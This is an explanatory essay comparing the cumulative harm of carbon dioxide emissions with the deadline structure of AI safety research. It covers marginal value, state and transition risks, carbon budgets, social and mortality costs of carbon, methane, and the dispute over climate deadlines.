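# Cumulative climate harm, AI safety deadlines and the value of individual contributions

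## Harm that accumulates and protection that must be ready in time

Very many people each contribute a little, for better or worse, to both climate change and the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), but timing affects the value of their contributions differently. Warming rises with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so each tonne adds to it, whenever someone releases it. Some AI safety research may help only if researchers finish it before AI systems reach a certain capability, or before a company deploys a particular system. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what their effort achieves and whether it can wait.

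Suppose one person burns less gas at home and so keeps a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air. Another spends a year on AI safety research, which looks for ways to make powerful AI systems do what people intend and to keep them under control. The first person has left the world very slightly cooler than it would have been. If she had saved the same tonne ten years later, the long-run effect on temperature would have been nearly the same. It is harder to say what the second person achieved. His year may have completed a safeguard just in time, but it may also have gone into an effort that would have succeeded without him, or into one that came too late. If he had started ten years later, his work might have had no chance of helping.

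### The two bare models

Carbon dioxide is an example of a cumulative stock, a quantity that builds up and persists, so that harm depends on its total and not only on this year's addition. Write S for total emissions and h(S) for the harm that they cause. A person who avoids a small amount d lowers the harm from h(S) to h(S − d), and the saving is about

h′(S) × d

Here h′(S) is the slope of the harm curve at S, the extra harm from one more tonne when the total is already S. Climate scientists measure the warming part of this slope with the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE). The formula contains no date, so a tonne emitted this year adds to the total in the same way as a tonne emitted in 2040.

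As an invented example, let h(S) = S² and let S be 100, so that total harm is 10,000. Avoiding one unit reduces harm to 9,801, a saving of 199, which is close to the 200 predicted by the slope. This saving is the marginal value, the difference that one more unit makes given what everyone else does. The average value, which divides total harm evenly over all the units, is only 100. The two values differ whenever the harm curve bends, and a person deciding what to do needs the marginal one.

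The second model describes a deadline structure, in which work counts fully if people finish it by a certain date and little or not at all afterwards. The unit of work is one researcher-year of safety work. The difficulty, D, is the total work that the problem requires. The deadline date is T, and W is all the relevant work, by everyone, that reaches completion before T. Humanity averts the catastrophe only if

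W at date T is at least D

Let L be the loss from the catastrophe. For now, let W exclude one person's unit. That unit is worth L if everyone else falls short by no more than one unit (W < D ≤ W + 1), and nothing otherwise.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that D is 100. If the others complete 80 units, one more brings the total to 81 and the catastrophe still happens. If they complete 120, the extra unit is unnecessary. If they complete 99, the extra unit prevents the catastrophe. Average value is a poor guide here because, with 120 units completed, it would credit each researcher with L/120 even though any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the outcome.

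### Uncertainty and discounting

Nobody knows D or T in advance, so the usual approach is to use a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each value an unknown quantity might take. Forecasters use the word "timelines" for a probability distribution over the date when AI becomes transformative, meaning that it changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The expected value of a distribution is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a unit of work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the decisive one (an invented figure), its expected value is L/10,000, even though L/10,000 is not one of the possible results.

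Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, puts the same idea into a formula for existential risks, the risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The expected value of a marginal unit of work on a problem X is

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

where p(X) is the probability that humanity will face X at all and m(X) is the probability that one more unit solves it. The size of the loss drops out because he compares only kinds of work whose benefits share a unit. Nearly all the difficulty sits in m(X), which one has to estimate without knowing how hard the problem is.

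Discounting means giving an effect less weight the later it comes. At 2% a year, harm 35 years away counts half as much as the same harm today. One reason to discount is impatience. Another is the chance that some other catastrophe will prevent the later benefit, which Cotton-Barratt treats as the catastrophe-rate part of a discount rate. Climate economists have long disagreed about which rate to use, a dispute that *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites as the Stern–Nordhaus debate.

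In the stock model, a higher discount rate reduces the weight given to later damage. With dangerous AI, it has two opposing effects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models economic growth under a risk of extinction from AI, finds that a more impatient society gives less weight both to future extinction and to the future growth for which it would be running the risk. Impatience therefore does not necessarily favour recklessness.

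### Four questions for both models

Late contributions still count in the stock model. Avoiding a tonne after the world has missed a temperature target still prevents about h′(S) of harm, and if the harm curve steepens, it prevents more than it would have if the world had met the target. In the deadline model, a unit that arrives after T adds nothing to W.

The two cases also differ in when people can make up for a missed contribution. A household that emits a tonne too many this year can emit a tonne less next year, and S ends up where it would have been. A researcher who loses a year can catch up, or someone else can do the work, but only before T. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related point when Andy Fitch interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* about his book *The Precipice* (2020). He said people mostly learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but after an existential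 catastrophe there is no later chance to apply the lesson.

Other people's actions affect the value of cutting a tonne of emissions only by changing the slope of the harm curve. They have no effect if harm rises in a straight line, and a gradual effect if the line curves. In the deadline model, the value of one more unit of work depends almost entirely on what others do. It is worth L if they complete 99 units, but nothing if they complete 80 or 120.

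Two contributions can have the same expected value but differ in how likely they are to have any effect and how large that effect would be. If climate harm rises smoothly with emissions, avoiding a tonne of emissions almost certainly does a very small amount of good. A unit of AI safety work will most likely change nothing, but it has a small chance of averting the whole loss. The objection of causal inefficacy holds that one person's contribution to a collective outcome makes no difference. It therefore challenges the value of a tiny, almost certain benefit in the climate model, and the value of a small chance of a very large benefit in the safety model.

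### State risks and transition risks

Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014), between state risks, which come from being in a certain condition, and step risks, which come from moving into a new one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls step risks "transition risks" in *The Precipice*. That name is now more common.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If we cannot deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, of which AI is perhaps the clearest example, begins only with the move to a new state, and its size does not in general depend on how long the move takes.

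Even a small state risk becomes large if it lasts. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of surviving a century would be about 90%, and the chance of surviving a thousand years would be about 37%. *What is existential security?* concludes that a civilisation can have a long future only if its yearly risk keeps falling or stays extremely low.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the distinction mathematically, using a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per period. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology a society has reached for a state risk, and on how fast technology is developing for a transition risk. The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard rate over all time, and the probability that civilisation survives is e^(−X).

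The effect of speed depends on which form the risk takes. If risk attaches to states, moving through the same sequence of technologies faster cannot raise the cumulative risk, and it lowers that risk whenever survival is possible at all, because society spends less time at each dangerous level. If risk attaches to transitions, the effect can go either way. When each new technology carries a fixed risk, as in the "Russian roulette" model that the economist Chad Jones published in 2016, speed makes no difference because society goes through the same number of risky transitions. These results assume that every technology speeds up together and that policy does not respond. Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can make survival impossible.

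AI could also end some state risks, since a well-behaved superintelligence might deflect asteroids or stop pandemics. Delaying it would therefore prolong our exposure to those risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research on giving AI the right goals lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay adds only about 0.0001% of natural risk, based on Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century. McAleese calls his figures very uncertain. Risks from other technologies, such as synthetic biology, are also a much stronger reason against delay than asteroids are.

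*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* derives a stopping rule from the same trade-off: wait until another year of safety progress would raise the chance of a safe launch by no more, in proportion, than a year of background risk would lower it. For illustration, if the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the launch risk falls by a tenth each year, the time to launch is when the launch risk is down to about 1%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) now likens the choice to risky surgery (a transition risk) for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient (a state risk). He reaches this view by counting only the interests of people who already exist, which makes waiting look much worse than if future generations were also counted.

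The distinction between stock and deadline models differs from the one between state and transition risks. State risk accumulates for as long as the world remains in a given state, whereas the carbon stock S would stop growing if emissions stopped. A warmer world can also be regarded as a state in which damage occurs every year. The tonnes emitted then determine how bad the state is, and h(S) combines this with how many years people endure it. State and transition risks, as Bostrom and Ord use the terms, are risks of existential catastrophe, while most of the harm in h(S) is less severe. Ord told Fitch that he finds it hard to imagine even very severe warming destroying humanity, though he thinks it makes other catastrophes more likely.

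A transition risk does not always have a deadline structure either. In McAleese's estimate, every year of research makes the transition a little safer, with no threshold to reach. The deadline model can produce the same straight-line decline in risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the problem needs no further work, and that otherwise D is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next fifty years of research. The risk then starts at 50% and drops by one percentage point a year, as in McAleese's estimate. But in the deadline model, each of those years has a 1% chance of being decisive and otherwise has no effect. The expected value of a year's research is the same in both models, but what any one researcher will turn out to have done is different.

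State risks can have deadlines too. Once astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course with Earth, a deflection system has to be ready before the asteroid arrives.

The term "transition risk" is used here in Ord's sense. Climate economists use it for something else. In *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (2024), it means a shock that comes with the shift to green energy, such as an invention that suddenly leaves fossil fuels with no role in energy production.

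### Comparing like with like

Both models are simplified. The climate also has thresholds, so the harm curve may not be smooth. Safety work may give partial protection, some of it may still help after T, and T moves if developers hurry or wait. The deadline model also gives equal weight to all work done before T. Ord disputes this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now on a distant risk has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, because early researchers can easily choose the wrong problem.

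A fair comparison must also compare acts of the same kind. Emitting a tonne causes harm, while safety research prevents it, and many people judge causing harm more severely than failing to prevent it. Comparing an emitted tonne with a year of research would confuse that moral difference with a structural one. A tonne avoided is better compared with a unit of safety work, since both leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. An emitted tonne corresponds to an act that adds to the danger from AI, such as work that speeds up progress in its capabilities and so brings T forward.

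## How each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to harm, and how much its date matters

To put numbers into the stock model, we need to know how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does and whether that harm depends on the date of its release. Each tonne raises the concentration of the gas in the air, which warms the planet, and the warming kills people, damages crops and floods coasts. Scientists understand the earlier steps much better than the later ones.

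### From a tonne in the air to a warmer planet

Carbon dioxide absorbs part of the heat that the Earth radiates towards space. People emit about 42 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of it a year, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), the latest annual update in a series on the state of the climate. The concentration in the air reached 425.6 parts per million (ppm) in 2025, 15.6 ppm more than in 2019. Each part per million amounts to about 7.8 Gt, so the air gained about 122 Gt while people emitted about 250 Gt. Oceans, plants and soils, known as carbon sinks, absorbed the rest.

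The warming from a tonne is the product of three quantities:

warming per tonne = share that stays in the air × extra heat trapped per unit in the air × surface warming per unit of heat trapped

All three change as emissions add up. Each added unit of carbon dioxide traps less extra heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at the wavelengths where it absorbs best. A rise from 300 to 600 ppm traps about as much extra heat as a rise from 600 to 1,200 ppm. The *Global Carbon Budget*, a summary from the international research network Future Earth, puts the present concentration about 52% above its pre-industrial level, so one more part per million now traps about two-thirds as much extra heat as it would have before industrialization.

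The other two quantities rise. As the ocean warms and takes in more carbon, it absorbs less of each additional tonne, so more stays in the air. The ocean also takes up 91% of the trapped heat, according to the IPCC's *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*. As the water warms, it takes up heat less readily, so more of the warming appears at the surface.

These changes roughly cancel out, and warming therefore rises almost in a straight line with total emissions. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, gave the slope of this line in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. Its best estimate of TCRE is 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Forster and colleagues still use 0.45 °C. A thousand gigatonnes is 10¹² tonnes, so one tonne warms the world by about

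0.45 / 10¹² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C

or somewhere between 2.7 and 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ °C. The slope is uncertain by more than a factor of two, but that does not affect the claim that the line is nearly straight. The same line is what allows scientists to calculate a remaining carbon budget, the carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated chance of staying below a stated temperature.

Each year's 42 Gt of carbon dioxide emissions adds about 0.019 °C of warming. Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming is currently rising by 0.027 °C a year. Most of the difference comes from other greenhouse gases and from declining air pollution, whose fine particles cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

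Warming rises roughly in a straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions, but only over a certain range. The IPCC has high confidence in this relationship for the totals its scenarios reach by 2050, while people are still emitting more carbon dioxide than they remove. It found limited evidence that the same warming per tonne applies once removals exceed emissions, so it is less certain how far later removals could make up for a late start.

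### After emissions stop

The date when a tonne of carbon dioxide is emitted would matter a good deal if its warming faded within a few decades or mostly arrived centuries later. To find out whether either happens, climate scientists study the zero emissions commitment, the change in global temperature after people stop emitting carbon dioxide.

Two processes then work against each other. The sinks go on drawing carbon dioxide out of the air, which cools the surface. Meanwhile the ocean comes closer to balance with the warmer air and takes up less heat, which warms the surface. MacDougall, Frölicher and colleagues (2020), in *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, separate these effects with an equation that amounts to

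λ × Z = ε × (N₀ − N) − F

Z is the zero emissions commitment. N₀ is the rate at which the planet takes up heat when emissions stop, and N is the rate at a later date. F is the heat-trapping effect lost as ocean and land absorb carbon. The factor ε expresses how strongly heat uptake affects surface temperature, and λ converts the result into degrees. If the two terms on the right are equal, the temperature does not change.

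The comparison included eighteen climate models. In the main experiment, carbon dioxide in the simulated air rose until emissions totalled 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon (about 3,670 Gt of carbon dioxide), some 40% more than people have emitted so far. Emissions then dropped to zero. Fifty years later, the temperature had changed by an average of −0.07 °C across the models, with individual results ranging from −0.36 to +0.29 °C. The review *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023) reports that the IPCC's best estimate of this change is zero, with substantial uncertainty.

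MacDougall and colleagues trace the still-common belief that past emissions have locked in a large amount of further warming to a calculation that includes future emissions. The IPCC's 2007 report gave prominence to this calculation, which held the concentration of greenhouse gases constant. Because sinks keep absorbing these gases, holding the concentration constant requires further emissions, which cause most of the extra warming in the calculation. Temperature change long after emissions stop is less certain. In one earlier simulation that stopped emissions at 2 °C, the planet cooled for some decades and then warmed again, by a further 0.5 °C after a thousand years.

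A tonne of carbon dioxide causes its warming within a decade or so, and that warming then stays at about the same level for centuries. The benefit of keeping that tonne out of the air also begins soon and lasts just as long.

### What the warming costs

Damage probably rises faster than temperature. People, crops and buildings are suited to the climate they developed in. A little warming leaves most of them within the range they can tolerate and prevents some deaths from cold, but each further increase pushes more of them outside that range. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) gives a central projection of about 100,000 extra deaths a year below 2 °C of warming and more than four million a year at 4 °C.

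Economists often represent this with a squared term. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* assumes that warming of T degrees reduces the size of the economy from Y₀ to

Y = Y₀ × e^(−γT²/2)

where γ sets how sensitive the economy is. The damage from a little more warming is then γ × Y × T. For an economy of a given size, an extra hundredth of a degree costs twice as much at 3 °C as at 1.5 °C. Tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, would add sudden jumps to this smooth curve.

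The social cost of carbon is the money value of all the damage from one more tonne, with later damage discounted. A rough calculation shows how it arises. *Have economists been underestimating the cost of climate change*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org, puts the assumption in most economic models at a loss of 1 to 3% of world output for each degree. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so a degree costs $1.1 to $3.3 trillion a year, and 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ of a degree costs between 50 cents and $1.50 a year. The tonne goes on doing this for centuries. If the damage starts at $1 a year, grows by 1.5% a year and is subject to a 2% discount rate, all of it together is worth

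$1 / (0.02 − 0.015) = $200

At a 3% discount rate, the same stream of damage is worth $67. At 2%, half of the $200 comes from damage more than 130 years away.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published similar official estimates in 2023. In today's dollars, they are $255 for a tonne emitted in 2025, $370 in 2050 and $490 in 2080. These conversions come from the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Social Cost of Carbon*, which criticizes the EPA for forecasting 300 years or more into the future. The objection has some force, because much of the total damage falls beyond the next century. But leaving out the later damage amounts to valuing it at zero, which is also a forecast, and a less plausible one. The estimates have also lost official support. According to the encyclopedia article *Social cost of carbon*, President Trump disbanded the US government's working group on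 the subject in 2025, and the EPA then announced that it would overhaul its calculations.

Other researchers think the usual estimates are too low. In *Meta-emulation*, Tol used a large database of published results to estimate what the social cost of carbon would be if studies used the assumptions of specialists in climate impacts, discounting and risk. The median rose by $29 per tonne of carbon, or about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The Earth.Org article describes a study with far larger losses per degree of warming than most models use, which would raise the social cost much more.

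Most of the money value of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide now comes from deaths, and it depends heavily on how economists value them. *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) keeps the physical damage the same and changes only how it is valued. Following the EPA, which values a life in proportion to the average income of the country where the person dies, gives a social cost of $237 per tonne. Valuing every life equally raises it to $380. Weighting all losses by how much money matters to people at each income level, with the average American as the reference, raises it to $3,567, and adding extra weight for the worst off raises it to $11,839. The highest value is 50 times the lowest, while the choice between Nordhaus's and Stern's discounting changes the paper's result by a factor of only four.

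### Counting deaths

Counting deaths directly avoids the problem of pricing them. Bressler's 2021 paper introduced the mortality cost of carbon, the number of people who die from the temperature effects of one more tonne. He searched 100 candidate studies and used three large ones to fit a curve that relates the death rate to warming. He then added the curve to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the calculation adds up over every year to 2100

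(rise in the death rate per degree) × (warming from the tonne) × (deaths that would occur anyway)

The estimate was 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per tonne, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes, which is about what three and a half Americans emit in their lifetimes.

That result assumes 4.1 °C of warming by 2100, which is hotter than most current projections. On a path to 2.4 °C, where the slope h′(S) is less steep, the figure is one death for every 9,318 tonnes. The lowest estimate is below zero because it has warming preventing more deaths from cold than it causes from heat. But the estimates may also understate deaths, because Bressler left out those from hunger, war, flooding and infectious disease.

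A rough check suggests that the original figure is too high for reasons specific to that estimate. Yearly deaths rise by about four million between 2 °C and 4 °C, and because the curve steepens throughout, its slope at 4 °C is about four million deaths a year per degree. A million tonnes warms the planet by 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ °C, which at 4 °C should cause about 1.8 deaths a year, or 9 in five years. Bressler's figure for the last five years of the century is 40. He acknowledges that other researchers have found faults in the climate part of DICE, but these may not explain the whole gap.

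Bressler's 2025 working paper uses a newer climate model and counts deaths from 2025 to 2300. It estimates one death for every 7,309 tonnes, assuming that people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer. Half of these deaths occur in the first hundred years, or one per 14,600 tonnes, compared with one per 4,434 tonnes over 80 years in the 2021 paper. If people stay as vulnerable as they are now, the new estimate is one death per 2,542 tonnes. Both new estimates are more credible than the 2021 figure, and the gap between them shows how much depends on whether poor countries will be able to afford protection. Bressler expects 83% of the deaths to occur in low and lower-middle-income countries. The news organisation ProPublica, reporting on his work, notes that Niger and Somalia face the highest death rates, although they have emitted very little.

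Researchers who agree on the number of deaths can still differ on the cost. The Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* puts the mortality cost of a tonne at $36.60 under high emissions, with a 2% discount rate and a valuation that accounts for the age of those who die. An earlier version of the study gave a similar figure, $38.10, but Bressler points out that that version also gave $149 when it counted every life equally at a global average value.

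### A tonne avoided in 2027 or in 2035

Suppose a person can avoid emitting one tonne of carbon dioxide in either 2027 or 2035, and that warming peaks in 2060, a date invented for this example. Either choice lowers the peak by 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C, but acting in 2027 also keeps the world cooler by that amount for eight more years.

The EPA's social cost of carbon rises from $255 a tonne in 2025 to $370 in 2050, which at first sight seems to favour waiting. If it grows steadily, by about 1.5% a year, avoiding a tonne is worth $263 in 2027 and $296 in 2035. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* applies the same growth rate to EPA estimates of damage within the United States. The cost rises because a later tonne enters a warmer world with a larger economy, so both T and Y in the damage formula are higher.

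But the $296 is a value in 2035. Discounted to 2027 at 2% a year, it is worth $253, which is $10 less than the value of acting at once. The $10 is the damage that a tonne emitted in 2027 does before 2035, since from then on it does the same damage as a tonne emitted in 2035. Spread over the eight years, that is about $1.25 a year, which is within the rough range of 50 cents to $1.50 calculated above.

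The later saving keeps 96% of the value of the earlier one. With growth g in the social cost, a discount rate r and a delay of n years, the share that remains is

((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ

At a discount rate of 3%, the same eight years leave 89%, and at 5% they leave 76%. A full calculation would also change g, because the social cost depends on the discount rate. Even so, people who discount heavily should clearly put more weight on acting early relative to acting late, while putting a lower value on both.

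Counting deaths, without discounting, gives much the same answer. In Bressler's 2021 results, a million tonnes emitted in 2020 causes 226 deaths by 2100. Only five of them fall between 2046 and 2050, compared with 40 in the last five years of the century. If the toll is no more than one death a year before 2050, a delay from 2027 to 2035 causes at most eight of the 226 deaths, or under 4%. An error in the overall death toll would not change these proportions if it scaled every year's deaths by the same factor.

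Early action may also have benefits beyond the effect of the tonne itself, such as lowering the price of a new technology by buying it before most people do. Those benefits depend on what a person buys and could easily exceed the 4%.

### How far a late start can be repaired

A household that has emitted a tonne too many could pay someone to take a tonne out of the air. For small amounts, Forster and colleagues consider it likely that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warms it. In some model studies, this symmetry weakens when people emit far too much and remove it later. To lower the temperature by 0.1 °C, people would have to remove and store about 220 Gt of carbon dioxide, which is more than five years of the world's present emissions. This would be on top of any removal needed to cancel continuing emissions.

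Storage must also last, because fossil carbon dioxide affects the climate for thousands of years, while fire, disease or a new use of the land can release the carbon that a forest has taken up. *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes* still finds value in temporary storage. It lowers peak warming in ambitious scenarios, where people soon stop adding carbon dioxide, and delays warming in less ambitious ones.

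The calculation for 2027 and 2035 also gives the value of this delay. A forest that stores a tonne for eight years and then burns down has done as much good as a person who avoids a tonne in 2027 but emits an additional one in 2035. At a 2% discount rate and 1.5% growth in the social cost, that is worth 4% of a permanent saving. Storage for 30 years is worth about 14%, and storage for a century about 39%. Storage would be worth more if the peak carried a particular danger and the storage lasted through it. *The Value of Reversible Carbon Storage in a Zero-Emissions World* likewise finds that the value of any storage depends strongly on how fast the world cuts emissions. It also warns that relying on cheap, reversible storage could delay the machines that take carbon dioxide from the air for durable storage, because the costs of these machines fall partly as people build more of them.

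Some damage, such as deaths in the hotter years, remains even if the temperature comes back down after overshooting a target. Sea level responds so slowly that much of its rise will come long after the warming that causes it. The IPCC expects it to keep rising for centuries to millennia and to stay high for thousands of years. Over the next 2,000 years, it projects a rise of 2 to 3 metres with warming limited to 1.5 °C and 2 to 6 metres with warming limited to 2 °C, though with low confidence. Cooling the air does not reverse the heating of the deep ocean or restore melted ice. Removing a tonne in 2070 can therefore prevent much of the later harm from a tonne emitted in 2030, but it can't undo the harm done in the forty years between.

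### Methane

Methane, which comes from cattle, rice fields, landfill sites and leaking gas pipes, behaves differently. It traps far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide, but it breaks down in the air after about 12 years on average. If people emit E tonnes a year for long enough, the amount in the air settles at about

12 × E

and stops growing. Constant methane emissions thus hold the extra warming roughly constant, apart from a slow further rise as the ocean catches up, while constant carbon dioxide emissions add the same amount of warming again every year. Methane's warming follows the rate of emission much more closely than the total.

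The date of a methane emission therefore matters a great deal for peak warming. If warming peaks in 2060, only about 6% of the methane emitted in 2027 will still be in the air, compared with 66% of the methane emitted in 2055. The effect of a delay in cutting emissions also fades. Suppose a farm delays a cut of one tonne of methane a year by five years. At the end of the delay, the air holds about 4 tonnes more methane than it would have, but 30 years later the excess is only a third of a tonne. The climate has mostly recovered by then, but that doesn't undo the harm the extra heat did to people and crops.

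The planet would cool if methane emissions stopped, but would only stop warming if carbon dioxide emissions did. In models described by MacDougall and colleagues, when every kind of emission ends at once, the world first warms because air pollution no longer shades it, then gradually cools as methane and other short-lived gases disappear. According to the IPCC, strong, rapid and lasting cuts in methane would limit the warming that comes from cleaning up the air.

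Statistics that convert methane into tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent" hide the difference between carbon dioxide, which accumulates, and methane, which mostly disappears within decades. Measured in this way over a hundred years, methane made up 9.3 of the 56.8 Gt that people emitted in 2024, according to Forster and colleagues. *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions* suggests matching methane with temporary removals instead. It adds up the discounted damage from a tonne of methane as its warming fades and the discounted damage that a temporary removal of carbon dioxide prevents, then calculates how long the removal must last for the two to be equal.

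### A cut that starts five years late

Delaying a single saving leaves the total the same in the end, but delaying the start of a yearly saving usually adds to it. Suppose that a household plans to replace its gas boiler in 2027 and so emit 10 tonnes less carbon dioxide a year, an invented figure and a large one for a single home. It puts the work off until 2032. By then it has emitted 50 tonnes more than it planned, and the world is warmer by

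50 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ = 2.25 × 10⁻¹¹ °C

At $255 a tonne, the 50 tonnes from the delay do about $12,750 of damage. Bressler's central estimate for 2025 is one death per 7,309 tonnes, which gives the delay about a 1 in 150 chance of causing a death.

The share of the benefit that the household loses depends on how long the saving would have continued. If the gas supply was due to close in 2057 anyway, the household saves 250 tonnes instead of 300 and loses a sixth of the benefit. If the supply was due to close in 2037, it saves 50 tonnes instead of 100 and loses half. In both cases the loss is proportional to the years missed, and each remaining year is worth about as much as it would have been without the delay.

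The household can also make up the difference. If it cuts another 5 tonnes a year starting in 2032, its total will be back to the planned level by 2042, and the only lasting harm will come from a few years of very slightly higher temperatures.

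## Deadlines and tipping points within climate change

A household that replaces its boiler five years late loses only part of the benefit, and can make up some of the loss. Yet campaigners, journalists and some scientists say climate change has a deadline, after which it will be too late. Most of these deadlines come from temperature targets that governments have chosen. The climate also has physical thresholds, at which a little more warming may do a great deal of harm, but nobody knows exactly where they are.

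### From a temperature target to a date

A limit on warming implies a limit on total carbon dioxide emissions, and so a remaining carbon budget. In simplified form, Forster and colleagues calculate it as

budget = (target − warming so far − warming still to come from other causes) / TCRE − corrections

The estimate for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C starts from human-caused warming of 1.24 °C, the average for 2016 to 2025. Methane, cleaner air and other causes besides carbon dioxide are expected to add another 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C, which at 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt allows about 360 Gt of carbon dioxide. This count begins in the middle of the decade, so the 213 Gt that people emitted between then and the end of 2025 is subtracted. Another 7 Gt is subtracted for feedbacks such as the carbon that thawing permafrost releases. These rounded figures leave about 140 Gt, and the published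 estimate is 130 Gt from the start of 2026.

At 42 Gt a year, emissions would use up the 130 Gt budget in a little over three years, by early 2029. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, also expect the budget to run out by 2029.

The date is much less certain than a countdown clock suggests. For the same starting point, January 2026, the Global Carbon Project estimated a budget of 170 Gt, which adds almost a year. The project's 2026 *Global Carbon Budget* puts the figure at 150 Gt, or less than four years of emissions at this year's 43.3 Gt, according to Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. The uncertainty within a single method is even larger. If TCRE were at the low end of its likely range and nothing else in the calculation changed, about 370 Gt would remain, enough for nearly nine years. At the high end, 34 Gt would remain, enough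 for ten months. Forster and colleagues add that success or failure in cutting other pollutants could raise or lower the budget by about 200 Gt, more than the budget itself.

The date also depends on how much people emit. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, a budget B would last 2B/E years, where E is the present yearly rate. For 130 Gt, that is a little over six years, instead of three at the present rate. If net emissions reached zero before the budget ran out, the deadline would never arrive.

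The date the planet reaches 1.5 °C may differ from the date the carbon budget runs out. Human-caused warming stood at 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade, so Forster and colleagues expect it to reach 1.5 °C around 2030. The two dates can differ because other pollutants also warm and cool the planet, and because some warming or cooling may occur after carbon dioxide emissions stop.

### After the target is missed

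In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to keep warming well below 2 °C and, more ambitiously, to limit it to 1.5 °C. The 2026 *Global Carbon Budget* estimates that 510 Gt of CO2 can still be emitted for a 1.7 °C target, or 12 years of current emissions, and 1,035 Gt for 2 °C, or 24 years. The deadline is therefore a convention that depends on which target is chosen.

Harm rises gradually with warming and does not jump when the world passes a target such as 1.5 °C. If total damage grows with the square of warming, a tonne of emissions does about 1.3% more damage at 1.51 °C than at 1.49 °C. The climate scientist Andrew Weaver said in an article carried by Fortune (2026) that 1.5 °C is not "some magical climate cliff".

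The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) has concluded that the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot (a temporary rise above the target). Its latest Emissions Gap Report, as described in the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), finds that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels, about 200 Gt, raises peak warming by around 0.1 °C. That is close to what the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE) predicts for any 200 Gt, whether it is emitted before or after warming passes 1.5 °C. A tonne avoided in 2031 will therefore lower peak warming by about as much as one avoided in 2028, even if the 1.5 °C carbon budget runs out in between.

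### The dispute over climate deadlines

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy et al., 2019) traces how the idea of a climate deadline took hold. The 1992 UN climate convention committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. Negotiators later expressed the danger as a temperature, scientists converted the temperature into a carbon budget, and others converted the budget into the time left. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that warming was likely to reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052. Journalists took the near end of that range and wrote headlines saying that the world had twelve years to avoid catastrophe.

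The early end of the range has turned out to be about right as a forecast of when warming will reach 1.5 °C. People were wrong to read it as the date when catastrophe begins or when action stops being useful.

Asayama and colleagues give several reasons why deadline rhetoric could backfire. Politicians who face a deadline may try to extend it by redefining the target so that it applies to the temperature after an overshoot. They can also turn to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide went on building up. That would only delay the problem, since people would later have to remove the carbon dioxide or keep up the cooling indefinitely. Emergency language may help justify such measures, or more authoritarian government. If the date passes without a visible disaster, the public may stop trusting climate science. Focusing on a single number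 can also draw attention away from other concerns, such as whether a policy is fair.

Their warning about redefined targets has held up well. UNEP now treats 1.5 °C as a level to which the world should return by the end of the century, and its executive director, Inger Andersen, told reporters that "1.5 target is still the goal". A cooler end to the century is worth having, so it would be unfair to call this only an evasion. But it does show how easily people can miss a conventional deadline and still keep it as a goal.

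Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discusses a 2017 warning in *Nature*, in which seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level. Emissions have not fallen since. The warning was roughly right about 1.5 °C but now looks premature for 2 °C, since the remaining carbon budget allows two more decades of emissions at the current rate. A reader who took 2020 as the last chance for both goals would have given up on 2 °C far too early.

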